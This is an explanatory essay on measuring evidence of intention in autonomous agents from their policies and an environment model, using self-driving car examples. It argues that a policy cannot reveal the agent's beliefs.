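# What an agent's policy and a model of its environment leave unknown about its beliefs

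## Policies, environment models and beliefs

An autonomous agent, such as a driverless car or a warehouse robot, follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on its situation. When an agent does harm, the people who must assign responsibility want to know whether it acted intentionally, and with most modern systems the policy is the best evidence they can hope to get. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that uses a policy and a mathematical model of the environment to measure how strongly the agent's behaviour points to an intention. The paper concedes that the method has no access to what the agent believed. This is a major limitation, because people usually decide whether someone meant to do something partly by asking what that person thought would happen.

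Suppose a self-driving car could have braked or swerved, and it swerved and hit a pedestrian. An investigator has the car's complete decision rule, which specifies what it would do in any situation, and a simulator that gives the correct probability of a collision after each action. She finds that swerving was much more dangerous than braking, but she still does not know whether the car believed this. It may have believed it and swerved for that reason, or it may have mistakenly believed that swerving was the safe option. She cannot use the simulator to decide between these explanations, because it gives the actual probability of a collision and not the probability the car assigned.

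### The model and the policy

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. As Cano Córdoba and colleagues define it, an MDP has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function. A state is one way the world could be. The transition function P takes a state, an action and a possible next state, and gives the probability that taking the action in the first state leads to the second. Given the current state and action, earlier ones don't affect this probability.

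The car example has four states. Before the decision, the pedestrian is either crossing out of the car's lane into the next one (*walking*) or has stopped in the car's lane (*standing*). After the decision, the state is either *collision* or *clear*. The collision probabilities below are illustrative, and the probability of *clear* is always one minus the probability of *collision*.

| State | Brake | Swerve |
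|---|---|---|
| *walking* | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *standing* | 0.7 | 0.1 |

So P(*walking*, swerve, *collision*) = 0.8, because a car that swerves follows the walking pedestrian into the next lane. If the car brakes instead, the pedestrian will probably be out of the lane. When the pedestrian stands still, swerving is safer than braking, because the car is too close to stop but can go past.

A policy gives an action for every state. This car's policy is to swerve in *walking* and brake in *standing*. Cano Córdoba and colleagues work mainly with policies that always give the same action in the same state, though they discuss how to extend the method to policies that randomise or have memory.

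A trace is a sequence of states, here *walking* and then *collision*. It is valid if, at every step, some action gives the next state a probability above zero. A trace leaves out the actions. Braking in *walking* also ends in a collision one time in five, so someone who had only the trace could not tell whether the car braked. The policy gives the car's action in *walking*, as well as in states that the car never visited.

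An MDP of this form doesn't describe what the agent wants or what the agent believes the probabilities are. Many versions include a payoff function, but Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave it out because the agent's intentions are the unknown in their problem.

### The believed model

The table above is the environment model, the analyst's MDP, whose transition probabilities the analyst assumes are true. The believed model consists of what the agent takes the transition probabilities and the present state to be. The two models can differ, and economists have formalized this. *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2015) defines a subjective MDP as an ordinary MDP, with its true transition function, plus a family of transition functions that the agent considers possible. The family need not include the true one.

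*A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk--Nash Equilibria* (2026) has a more compact version, which fixes one member of the family. The states, actions, rewards and discount factor (the weight on later rewards) stay the same, but the believed function replaces the true one. The agent ranks policies by the total discounted reward it expects under the believed function, while the true function still determines what happens. For a car that counts a collision as −1 and anything else as 0, the true expected reward of swerving in *walking* is −0.8. If the car believes that swerving carries a risk of only 0.1, it computes −0.1. If it also puts the risk of braking at 0.7, it will swerve in order to avoid the pedestrian.

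A car can arrive at those two wrong numbers in different ways. It may be wrong about which state it is in. Its camera shows a walking pedestrian, but its software classifies the pedestrian as standing, so it reads the wrong row of the right table. Or it may be wrong about what its actions do. It correctly sees a walking pedestrian, but it expects walking pedestrians to stop short of the next lane and standing ones to walk into it, so the two rows of its table are swapped. The first car needs better perception, and the second needs a better model of pedestrians. Both cars behave the same way in *walking*, and if the first car also mistakes standing pedestrians for walking ones, the two cars have the same policy. A car that has accurate beliefs and aims to hit people also has that policy.

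Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, the doctoral thesis in which he reworked the method, gives an example of an error about the state. A car's perception confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, so it accelerates to 80 km/h in a zone where the limit is 30. The agent in Esponda and Pouzo's models goes wrong in the other way. She observes the state in every period and is mistaken only about the transitions. The 2023 paper's own list of reasons why perfect knowledge is implausible contains both kinds, since it has imprecise sensors in it as well as inaccurate models of other agents. (It also has limited resources for computing the policy, which need not involve any false belief.)

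Some mistakes don't fit neatly under either description. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) uses an example from the philosophical literature in which Louis, driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis thinks the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people, so the set of states he distinguishes is itself wrong. The two descriptions are enough for a car choosing between braking and swerving.

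Ward and colleagues also point out that the same kind of formal model can represent either the world itself or the agent's own representation of it. The second reading is standard for questions about intent, but the first is more useful for inferring intentions from observed behaviour. The mathematics looks the same either way, so the analyst has to choose one reading and keep to it.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues are not entirely consistent about whether their MDP represents the environment or the agent's knowledge of it. Their method requires a correct model of the environment and takes its probabilities from that model, but in discussing the philosophical background they describe the same MDP as a model of the agent's knowledge. It can be both only if the agent's beliefs about the environment are correct. Cano Córdoba's thesis has a similar inconsistency. His definition of commitment to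 a goal depends on whether the agent believes the goal is still reachable, but for that belief he uses the highest probability of reaching the goal in the environment model.

He does allow for an agent that is trained in one MDP and then judged in a slightly different one. This is one reason he counts a policy as evidence of intention even when it is somewhat worse than the best one for reaching the goal. That seems right for small errors, but the careful car with its rows exchanged makes a large one. In both states it picks the action most likely to end in a collision, so the intention quotient, the method's main score, is as high as possible.

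### Why information is not belief

Cano Córdoba and colleagues stipulate that the state includes any information available to the agent for deciding what to do. One could therefore object that the agent's beliefs add nothing to what is already in the state.

The state contains all the information the agent has, but it may also contain much that the agent lacks. In the traffic scene that Cano Córdoba and colleagues built as a test, a parked truck blocks the car's view of the pedestrian. Their state records both the truck and the pedestrian's position, so an analyst can read that position off the model even at a moment when the car could not have seen anyone there.

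Even when the agent has the information, it still has to draw a conclusion from it. Two cars that both want to avoid collisions and both have the table right can draw different conclusions from the same blurred image. Suppose the image is twice as likely to come from a walking pedestrian as from a standing one. The first car initially gave the two states even odds, so it now puts *walking* at two thirds. The second car has driven only on streets where people mostly stand still, and it began with odds of four to one on *standing*, so the image raises its probability for *walking* to only one third.

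With the numbers in the table, braking is safer whenever *walking* is more likely than not. The first car calculates a risk of about 0.37 if it brakes and 0.57 if it swerves, so it brakes. The second calculates about 0.53 for braking and 0.33 for swerving, so it swerves. The cars used the same image, goal and arithmetic, but acted differently because they started with different expectations.

More information would often bring the two cars' beliefs closer together, but not always. If an agent's starting beliefs give the true transition function zero probability, updating on evidence cannot lead the agent to it. One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is a worker who does not realise that she is more likely to lose her job when finding another is hardest. She learns from what happens to her by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, but she ends up too pessimistic about finding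 work and accepts wages that are too low. Her error comes from the limited range of explanations she considers, not from her information.

An analyst can include the agent's belief in the state, as Esponda and Pouzo do in the general form of their problem, where the agent's situation is a pair made up of the physical state and the agent's current belief. This works because they are building the agent, so they can choose its initial belief and assume that it revises that belief by Bayes' rule. An investigator studying a car that someone else trained has neither a known initial belief nor a known rule for revising it. She can add a variable for the car's belief to her model, but to set its value she would already have to know what the car believes.

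### Agents whose beliefs are in the code

An observer can know what some programs believe. In the older tradition of symbolic AI, researchers built belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents on ideas from the philosopher Michael Bratman and the computer scientists Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff. A BDI agent stores what it believes, what it wants and what it intends to do, and derives its actions from these. If a car were a BDI agent, its memory might hold one entry recording that a pedestrian is standing and another recording that the car intends to pass on the left. Cano Córdoba and colleagues remark that it is easy to find out whether a BDI agent intended harm, because one can read its intentions in the code. One can read its beliefs there too.

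In reinforcement learning, by contrast, training adjusts the agent's parameters so that its actions earn more reward, and nobody writes an entry for what it believes or intends. The 2023 paper makes this point about intentions, and the thesis extends it to beliefs and reasoning. BDI frameworks can't easily be applied to learned agents either. Ward and colleagues object that these frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive, which the designer supplies without defining it further, and that they combine poorly with statistical learning.

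This contrast is a little too simple, because some learning agents do carry an explicit model of what their actions lead to. In model-based reinforcement learning, as *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) describes it, the agent learns an approximation of the transition function, and a planning algorithm uses it to produce the policy. The paper focuses on the case it treats as common, in which no model the agent could learn matches the true function in every state. If the car worked this way, the investigator could look up swerving in *walking* in its learned model and perhaps find 0.1 where her own table has 0.8. She would then know something about the accident that she could not have learned from the policy alone. Cano Córdoba similarly grants that, for the car that misreads speed signs, inspecting its internals might show that it was only trying to go as fast as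 the limit allowed.

### The concession

In their discussion section, Cano Córdoba and colleagues write that studying policies in an MDP does not give knowledge of the agent's beliefs about the world, a limitation they call intrinsic. They say this matters because an agent that intends an outcome must act believing that its actions are a good way to bring it about, for which they cite Bratman. Belief is also central to the formal definitions of responsibility and blame that Joseph Halpern and others have developed. They conclude that "we can only claim incomplete evidence of intentional behavior".

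They attribute this only partly to missing beliefs, and partly to the uncertainty in any probabilistic setting. The thesis adds that an agent acting at random might behave like an intentional one by chance. The two sources of doubt need different remedies. Observing the car in many more situations makes a coincidence less and less likely. It does much less to resolve doubt about the car's beliefs, because a car that regularly mistakes walking pedestrians for standing ones will keep swerving into them however long it is tested.

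## How evidence of intention is computed from a policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues compare the agent's policy with other policies it could have followed. The investigator picks an event, such as a collision, and calculates how likely it is under the agent's policy, under the policy most likely to cause it, and under the policy most likely to avoid it. If the event is nearly as likely under the agent's policy as under the policy most likely to cause it, she counts this as evidence of intention, provided that the agent's choices made a real difference to the outcome.

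### If the agent knew everything

Following Rao and Georgeff, Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed itself to reaching. They start with an idealised agent that knows its environment perfectly. If this agent intends to reach those states, its policy will give the highest possible probability of reaching them. So under their first definition, an agent shows evidence of intentional behaviour in a state if its policy achieves that maximum, and evidence of non-intentional behaviour if it falls short by any amount.

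The car that swerves in *walking* and brakes in *standing* meets this definition in both states, because it always takes the riskier action.

This definition is too strict, since a driver who tries to hit someone but does it slightly imperfectly would show evidence of not intending to. It is also too lenient when the agent's choices make no difference. If ice made the risk of collision 0.8 whether the car braked or swerved, every policy would achieve the maximum risk, and even the most careful car would show evidence of intending to collide.

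In the thesis, Cano Córdoba drops the verdict of non-intention from this definition. But he also writes that an agent with perfect knowledge has an intention if and only if its policy maximises the probability, whereas the 2023 paper claimed only that an agent with the intention would maximise it. The stronger version has the odd consequence that every agent would have every intention in an environment where no action ever made a difference.

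### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

To handle imperfect agents, the investigator needs to know, for each state, the probability of reaching the event under the agent's own policy, and the highest and lowest probabilities that any admissible policy could give. She gets these from probabilistic model checking, a family of algorithms that compute such probabilities exactly. Fixing a policy leaves only chance in the MDP, so the event has a definite probability from every state. The algorithms can also find the highest and lowest probabilities without trying every policy.

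Cano Córdoba and colleagues combine the three numbers into two scores:

scope of agency = highest − lowest

intention quotient = (actual − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

In *walking*, the scope of agency is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The quotient is 1 for a car that swerves and 0 for one that brakes. A car that tossed a coin to choose between them would have an actual probability of 0.5 and a quotient of 0.5. On the icy road the scope is 0, so the car's behaviour there gives no evidence about its intentions.

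The scores depend on which policies the investigator includes in the comparison. If she also included a policy of stopping so early that a collision in *walking* became impossible, the lowest collision probability would fall to 0. A car that brakes would then have a quotient of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 instead of 0, though it behaves as before. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude unrealistically slow cars, such as ones that stop when nobody is nearby.

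All three probabilities come from the environment model. The believed model appears nowhere in either formula. For a car whose two rows are exchanged, so that in *walking* it expects a risk of 0.7 from braking and 0.1 from swerving, this makes all the difference:

| Model used for *walking* | Lowest | Highest | Actual (swerve) | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment model | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
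| Believed model | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |

Given its own beliefs, the car did as much as it could to avoid the pedestrian, but the investigator doesn't have the numbers in the second row.

### From one state to a trace

An accident usually involves more than one decision, so the investigator needs scores for a whole trace. The scope of agency of a trace is the plain average of the scopes of its states. For the quotient, Cano Córdoba and colleagues use a weighted average, with each state's scope as its weight, so that decisions count for more where they matter more:

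trace quotient = sum of (scope × quotient) / sum of scopes

This simplifies. A state's quotient has the scope as its denominator, so multiplying by the scope cancels it and leaves the gap between the actual and the lowest probability:

trace quotient = sum of (actual − lowest) / sum of (highest − lowest)

Adding an earlier state to the car example shows how the weighting works. In *kerb*, the pedestrian is waiting at the roadside, and the car can keep its speed or slow down. The next state is *walking* with probability 0.6 if the car keeps its speed and 0.3 if it slows down, because slowing down gives the pedestrian more time to cross before the car arrives. The only other possible next state is *clear*.

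Suppose the car slows down in *kerb* and then swerves in *walking*. From *kerb*, its probability of a collision is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The safest policy is to slow down and then brake, which lowers the probability to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The most dangerous is to keep the same speed and then swerve, which raises it to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

| State | Lowest | Actual | Highest | Actual − lowest | Scope | Quotient |
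|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *kerb* | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| *walking* | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The trace quotient is (0.18 + 0.60) / (0.42 + 0.60), or about 0.76. A plain average of the two quotients would be 0.71.

The *kerb* row also shows that a state's quotient depends on later actions as well as the one taken there. Slowing down was the safest thing the car could do in *kerb*, but the state's quotient is 0.43 rather than 0 because the calculation includes the car's later swerve. So one bad decision near the end of a trace also raises the quotients of the states before it.

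In the last state the car has already collided, so the probability of reaching a collision is 1 under every policy. The scope is therefore 0, and the quotient is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. The simplified formula still works, because the collision adds nothing to either sum, but including *collision* lowers the average scope from 0.51 (over *kerb* and *walking*) to 0.34. Cano Córdoba and colleagues include the final state in the trace in their formal set-up, but in their traffic example they describe the trace as the states before the collision. With their scope threshold, whether this car gets a verdict would depend on whether the final state is included.

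### Thresholds and verdicts

The investigator sets a minimum for the average scope of agency and two thresholds for the quotient. If the scope is high enough, she reports evidence of intentional behaviour when the quotient is at or above the upper threshold, and evidence of non-intentional behaviour when it is at or below the lower threshold. In every other case, she reports that there is not enough evidence.

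In their traffic study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues set the scope threshold at 0.5 and the quotient thresholds at 0.25 and 0.75. By these standards, the car that slows down and then swerves shows evidence of intention, as long as the investigator leaves the collision out of the trace. It would not have done so with the plain average.

Cano Córdoba calls these values reasonable but arbitrary. He suggests that all stakeholders ideally agree on the thresholds beforehand and adapt them to the standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil cases. The comparison with legal standards of proof needs care, because a quotient of 0.76 does not mean there is a 76% chance that the car meant to hit anyone.

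He also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is one minus the quotient for reaching it, and that the scope is the same for both. A car with a quotient of 0.2 for collisions has a quotient of 0.8 for avoiding them. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, any evidence that a car did not intend a collision is therefore also evidence that it intended to avoid one.

### Counterfactual traces

If the original trace is inconclusive, the investigator examines similar ones. On their conference poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues distinguish two counterfactual questions: what the agent could have done differently, and how it would have behaved in different situations. The investigator uses the highest and lowest probabilities to answer the first question and the similar traces to answer the second.

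The paper describes three ways to generate counterfactual traces. A human expert can write them by hand, starting from questions such as what would have happened if the pedestrian had been visible earlier. The expert can also choose which state variables to vary and how far, and let a computer generate the combinations. The third way, which needs the least expertise, is to have a computer search for traces whose states lie within a set distance of the original ones, using a measure of how similar two states are. Such measures exist for any MDP, but they take a lot of computation, and it is hard to explain why two states came out as close.

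The traffic study uses the second way. In the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues vary what they call the integral variables, such as the position of the car, and hold the peripheral ones fixed. But their formula gives each varied variable a single value for the whole trace, which makes no sense for the position of a moving car. Cano Córdoba corrects this in his thesis by redefining both terms. There, the integral variables are the ones that make up the sequence of events, such as positions and speeds, and he leaves them unchanged. The peripheral variables are features of the surroundings that don't change during the trace, such as a puddle or a parked truck, and he varies these.

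The definitions in both works keep only traces that end in the event. (For the distance-based way, the printed condition applies to the last state of the original trace, which seems to be a mistake.) This doesn't necessarily bias the evidence against the agent, because a trace only has to be possible under some sequence of actions, and the agent's own policy might never produce it. A careful car can have a low quotient throughout a trace that ends in a collision, because its own policy would probably have avoided the collision. The filter removes situations in which no collision could have happened, whatever the car did.

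The investigator adds counterfactual traces in batches and averages the scores over the whole set, including the original trace. She stops when the averages are enough to reach a verdict or when she reaches a preset limit.

Because she stops at the first verdict, she may never consider a situation that would have changed it. For example, if a car swerves in every state and the trace consists of *walking* alone, the scope is 0.6 and the quotient is 1, so the verdict is intention and she generates no counterfactuals. In *standing*, swerving is the safer action and the car's quotient is 0. Its average quotient over both states is 0.5, which gives no verdict. The car that swerves in *walking* and brakes in *standing* would still have a quotient of 1 over both states. Cano Córdoba acknowledges that a high quotient in a single state may have other explanations, but his procedure doesn't require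 her to check other states once she has a verdict.

### The traffic study

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the method on a simulated street about 60 metres long. A car approaches a crosswalk, a parked truck blocks its view, and part of the road is slippery. A pedestrian starts to cross and the car hits them.

At each step the car can brake, accelerate or coast, at speeds of up to five metres per second. Braking and accelerating usually change its speed by one or two metres per second, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian, who is part of the environment in the model, can move one metre in any direction or stay put. The pedestrian moves randomly but tends to use the crosswalk and keep out of the car's way. The resulting MDP has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. In the thesis, Cano Córdoba reports that each model-checking calculation generally takes less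 than a second.

Both the paper and the thesis define a collision as the car and the pedestrian being within five metres of each other along the road *or* across it. This would count a pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the same lane as a collision, so "or" is presumably a misprint for "and".

On the original trace, the car's quotient was 0.73 and the average scope of agency was 0.18. The car's policy was close to the most dangerous one, but on a slippery road even the safest policy could do little to prevent the collision. This gave no verdict, so the next step was to generate counterfactuals.

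For these, Cano Córdoba and colleagues varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, whether the truck was there, and a "hesitancy factor" for the pedestrian. The name is confusing, because a higher value makes the pedestrian less cautious. At 0 the pedestrian never steps into danger, and at 1 the pedestrian ignores the car. They drew values at random from a range around the original ones and added five traces at a time. The results are averages over five runs:

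| Traces, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 traces, both scores met their thresholds, which counted as evidence of intentional behaviour. The quotient had already passed 0.75 after the first batch, and the other 15 traces were needed only to raise the scope. Cano Córdoba notes that the scope tends to be high when the road is less slippery, the pedestrian is less cautious and the truck is gone.

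The truck may have kept the car from seeing the pedestrian, which would be an innocent explanation for its failure to brake. Removing the truck from some of the traces helps to test this, since the investigator can check what the policy does with a clear view. But the formulas have no term for what the car can see, and the state includes the pedestrian's position even when the truck hides them. So on the original trace, the investigator may be comparing the car with policies that use information it didn't have. Even with the truck gone, the car may misjudge where the pedestrian is going, and none of the quantities the investigator varies would reveal that.

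Cano Córdoba and colleagues then compared three cars in the same scenario. They built one to hit the pedestrian, one to drive as fast as possible with little regard for the pedestrian's safety, and one to drive safely.

| Car | Traces | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built to hit the pedestrian | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Fast and careless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
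| Safe | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The scope of agency depends on the environment and the admissible policies, not on the car. It differs between the rows because the cars went through different sets of sampled traces.

For the careless car, Cano Córdoba and colleagues reached their limit of 100 traces without a verdict. Its quotient seemed to settle at about 0.53, so more traces would probably not have helped. The outcome depends on the thresholds, as they acknowledge, and an upper threshold of 0.5 would have put the careless car in the same category as the malicious one. A middling score fits a car that ignores the pedestrian. In the simpler example, the car that always swerves also ignores what the pedestrian is doing, and it scores 0.5 over the two states.

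These results are encouraging but do not validate the method. Cano Córdoba explains that he and his colleagues made both the trace and the malicious car by hand, and that agreement between the scores and the designs only shows how the method works. He suggests a study with human participants to check whether the scores match people's judgements of intention. It would also help to test a car with good intentions but false beliefs, since none of the three was designed that way.

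### Changes in the thesis

Cano Córdoba gives three reasons why an agent that intends an event might not have the best policy for reaching it. Its training may have stopped too early. It may have to trade off several goals, like the malicious car in the study, which he programmed to get to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it had the chance. Or it may have trained in an environment that differs slightly from the analyst's model. The two may have different transition probabilities, or one may be a simplification of the other, as when an agent trains in a continuous world and the analyst divides that world into discrete states. In all three cases he expects the policy to stay close to the best one, so he uses a graded score.

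He also defines commitment, drawing on work by Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. In their account, an agent with an intention keeps pursuing its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or can't achieve it. In his version, an agent is committed to an event along a trace if, from some state onwards, its quotient stays at or above a high threshold wherever the event is still open. An event is open if its highest probability is not close to 0 and its lowest probability is not close to 1.

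As printed, this definition is too easy to satisfy, because "some state" can be the last one. If the trace ends in a collision, the event is no longer open in that state, so there is nothing left to check and the agent counts as committed. Even a car that braked in *walking* but still collided would count. The analyst could avoid this by requiring commitment from an earlier state. If that state were *walking*, the car that swerves would still count as committed, but the car that brakes would not.

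In discussing the method's limits, Cano Córdoba also drops the paper's phrase "incomplete evidence". He now claims evidence of intentional behaviour but makes no stronger claim about the agent's actual intention. He accepts that the method may classify a faulty system as intentional, as with the car that misreads speed-limit signs. He argues that such a car speeds systematically, so for other road users it is functionally equivalent to one that speeds on purpose.

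He adds that negligence and recklessness should produce intermediate quotients, especially in counterfactual traces. A malicious driver waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, whereas a careless one behaves the same way wherever the pedestrian is. This difference may well distinguish a malicious driver from a careless one, but not from a car with its rows exchanged, which also adjusts its behaviour to the pedestrian.

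## Why a policy does not determine the beliefs behind it

The car with its rows exchanged is one case of a general problem. Many combinations of belief and goal lead to the same policy, so we can't tell from the policy alone which of them produced it. A simpler version of the example, with one decision and new numbers, makes this easier to see.

### Five cars

A pedestrian is in front of a car that can swerve or brake. The true probability of hitting the pedestrian is 0.9 if the car swerves and 0.2 if it brakes. Braking also delays the car. The scope of agency is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and the intention quotient is 1 for a car that swerves and 0 for one that brakes.

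Five cars face this decision. They differ in what they want and in what they believe the two risks are. The last column gives the quotient each car would have if the investigator could replace the environment model with the car's own beliefs.

| Car | Wants | Believed risk of swerving | Believed risk of braking | Action | Quotient | Quotient by its own beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed harmer | a collision | 0.9 | 0.2 | swerve | 1 | 1 |
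| Mistaken avoider | no collision | 0.1 | 0.6 | swerve | 1 | 0 |
| Informed hurrier | to save time | 0.9 | 0.2 | swerve | 1 | 1 |
| Mistaken harmer | a collision | 0.1 | 0.6 | brake | 0 | 1 |
| Informed avoider | no collision | 0.9 | 0.2 | brake | 0 | 0 |

The mistaken avoider swerves to save the pedestrian. The informed hurrier knows that swerving will probably hit the pedestrian, but it swerves because it cares only about time and braking would slow it down. The mistaken harmer has the same false beliefs as the mistaken avoider, so it brakes to cause a collision and usually fails.

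Using the thresholds from the traffic study, Cano Córdoba and colleagues would report evidence of intention for all three cars that swerved and evidence of non-intention for both cars that braked. But only one of the swerving cars was trying to hit someone, and one of the braking cars was also trying to.

Knowing the cars' beliefs would correct two of these verdicts, as the last column shows. It would not distinguish the informed hurrier from the informed harmer, because those two cars have the same beliefs and differ only in what they want.

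### Any policy fits any beliefs

If the investigator assumes nothing about the car's goal, any model the car might believe, however far-fetched, is consistent with any policy.

The proof is short. Take any believed model and any policy that always gives the same action in the same state. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes, and 0 whenever it takes another. It can never earn more than 1 per step, so with a discount factor γ below 1, the most it can collect is

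1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

The agent collects exactly this amount by following the policy, because it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it departs from the policy in some state, it loses that step's reward and can't make up for it later. So the policy is optimal, and no other policy does as well from every state. The believed transition probabilities affect which states the agent expects to visit, but not what it should do, because the same reward is available in every state.

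The proof assumes that the process never stops. In the car example, *collision* and *clear* each lead back to themselves, and the car keeps earning a reward of 1 there. If the rewards ended with the collision, a car might depart from the policy just to keep earning them.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) mentions this kind of reward as a pathological case. It allows any positive reward for the prescribed action, which is slightly too permissive if the amount varies between states. If staying in one state gives a reward of 1 per step and staying in another gives 100, a patient agent in the first state would give up a step's reward to move to the second, even if the policy prescribes staying. Giving the same reward for the prescribed action in every state avoids this.

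Policies that randomise need a different reward and an assumption about why the agent randomises. The usual assumption is that the agent follows the softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its action value. An action value is the total reward the agent expects if it takes the action now and then continues as usual. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that such an agent reproduces any policy if its reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability the policy gives that action.

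For example, a car that swerves three times out of four would get a reward of log 0.75 = −0.29 for swerving and log 0.25 = −1.39 for braking. Taking exponentials gives back 0.75 and 0.25. For a softmax agent, the value of being in a state is the logarithm of the sum of these exponentials. They are probabilities and add up to 1, so every state has a value of 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the value of either action, whatever the car believes about where its actions lead.

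### Ordinary goals

Nobody builds a car whose only goal is to do whatever it already does, so an investigator would be right to ignore these degenerate goals. But in ignoring them, she makes an assumption about the car's goals that she didn't get from its policy.

The assumption does rule out some beliefs. The car in the earlier example swerves when the pedestrian is walking and brakes when the pedestrian is standing. If it cares only about whether there is a collision, it cannot believe that swerving is riskier than braking in both states. With that belief, it would swerve in both if it wanted a collision and brake in both if it wanted to avoid one.

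Even with ordinary goals, the same policy can have opposite explanations. Suppose an avoider has the same beliefs as a harmer, but with the two outcomes swapped, so that wherever the harmer expects a collision with probability 0.9, the avoider expects one with probability 0.1. The action that the harmer thinks most likely to cause a collision is the one that the avoider thinks least likely to cause one, so both cars choose it. The avoider that matches the informed harmer expects a collision with probability 0.1 if it swerves and 0.8 if it brakes. The same construction works for any number of states and decisions, as long as every drive ends in either *collision* or *clear*, so testing the two cars in more situations would never tell them apart.

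An avoider that is wrong about every risk in every situation is implausible, because designers who wanted it to avoid collisions would surely have noticed that it kept causing them. This is a good reason to prefer the other explanation, but it comes from knowledge of how people build and test cars. The mistaken avoider only has to be wrong about one kind of situation, which its designers may never have tested.

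### What a known goal leaves open

Suppose the investigator does know the goal. The car counts a collision as a loss of 1 and the delay from braking as a loss of *c*. It then swerves if

believed risk of swerving − believed risk of braking < *c*

If the delay carries no penalty, the investigator learns only that the car believes swerving is the safer action. The mistaken avoider's 0.1 and 0.6 satisfy the inequality, but so do 0.3 and 0.31, or 0.9 and 0.95. With the last pair, the car is right about swerving and wrong only about braking.

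If she is unsure of *c*, she learns even less. With a *c* of 0.05, the car might put the risk at 0.24 if it swerves and 0.20 if it doesn't, and swerve anyway to save time. With a *c* above 0.7, it might know the true risks and still swerve. That car does care about the pedestrian, but it counts the delay as more than 70% as bad as a collision. The swerve could therefore come from a car that wants to avoid the pedestrian but is wrong about the risks, from one that knows the risks and is in a hurry, or from many cars in between, with different mixtures of false belief and impatience.

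Each further action the car rejects gives another inequality. Together, the inequalities shrink the range of possible beliefs, but a finite number of them normally leaves a range rather than a single point.

A policy that randomises gives equations that the agent's beliefs must satisfy. Suppose a softmax car swerves 62% of the time and brakes otherwise, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and none for the delay. The logarithm of 0.62/0.38 is about 0.5, so the car must believe that a collision is about 0.5 more probable if it brakes than if it swerves. The investigator still doesn't know either probability, because 0.1 for swerving and 0.6 for braking fit the policy as well as 0.3 and 0.8 do.

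### Why only differences in value can be recovered

The last calculation is an instance of a more general result. An agent's rewards, beliefs and discount factor determine its policy. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences from behaviour, Rawat and Rust (2026) ask whether an observer can recover all three from the policy. The combination is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the policy, regardless of how much data the observer has.

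Her first step is to recover the action values. Under the softmax rule, with its scale set to 1, the probabilities of two actions *a* and *b* in the same state satisfy

log (probability of *a* / probability of *b*) = value of *a* − value of *b*

Adding 10 to the value of every action in a state would multiply all the exponentials by the same factor, which cancels when the observer divides one action's probability by another's. So the observer can work out from the policy how much better the agent considers one action than another, but not how good it considers either one.

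Even the exact differences would not give her the beliefs, because each action value already combines belief and reward:

value of an action = immediate reward + discount factor × expected value of the next state

The agent calculates that expected value using the probabilities it believes. Three of the cars show that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same difference in expected value between swerving and braking. The mistaken avoider values swerving at −0.1 and braking at −0.6, a difference of 0.5. The difference is also 0.5 for an informed hurrier that counts the delay as a loss of 0.5, and about 0.5 for an informed harmer that counts a collision as a gain of about 0.71, since 0.71 × (0.9 − 0.2) is about 0.5. If all three followed the softmax rule, each would swerve 62% of the time.

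The observer cannot tell why the agent randomises. Economists usually assume that its preferences fluctuate in ways they can't observe, whereas machine-learning researchers often assume that it gets a bonus for being unpredictable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that, with suitable settings, the two assumptions predict exactly the same data.

### Counting the unknowns

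In an MDP with 10 states and 3 actions, a policy gives three probabilities for each state. These add up to 1, so only two of them are free, and the whole policy supplies 20 independent numbers.

The reward function has one number for each of the 30 state-action pairs. The believed model has ten next-state probabilities for each pair, but only nine are free because they too add up to 1, which makes 270 free numbers in all. The investigator therefore has 20 numbers from which to work out 300, or 301 if she doesn't know the discount factor.

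Rawat and Rust's formula gives 321 for the same case. They count all ten probabilities for each pair but only two rewards per state. They also say there are "more equations than unknowns", which must be a slip, since they are arguing the opposite.

| What the investigator already knows | Unknowns | Numbers from the policy | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither rewards nor beliefs | 300 | 20 | 280 |
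| The beliefs | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| The rewards | 270 | 20 | 250 |

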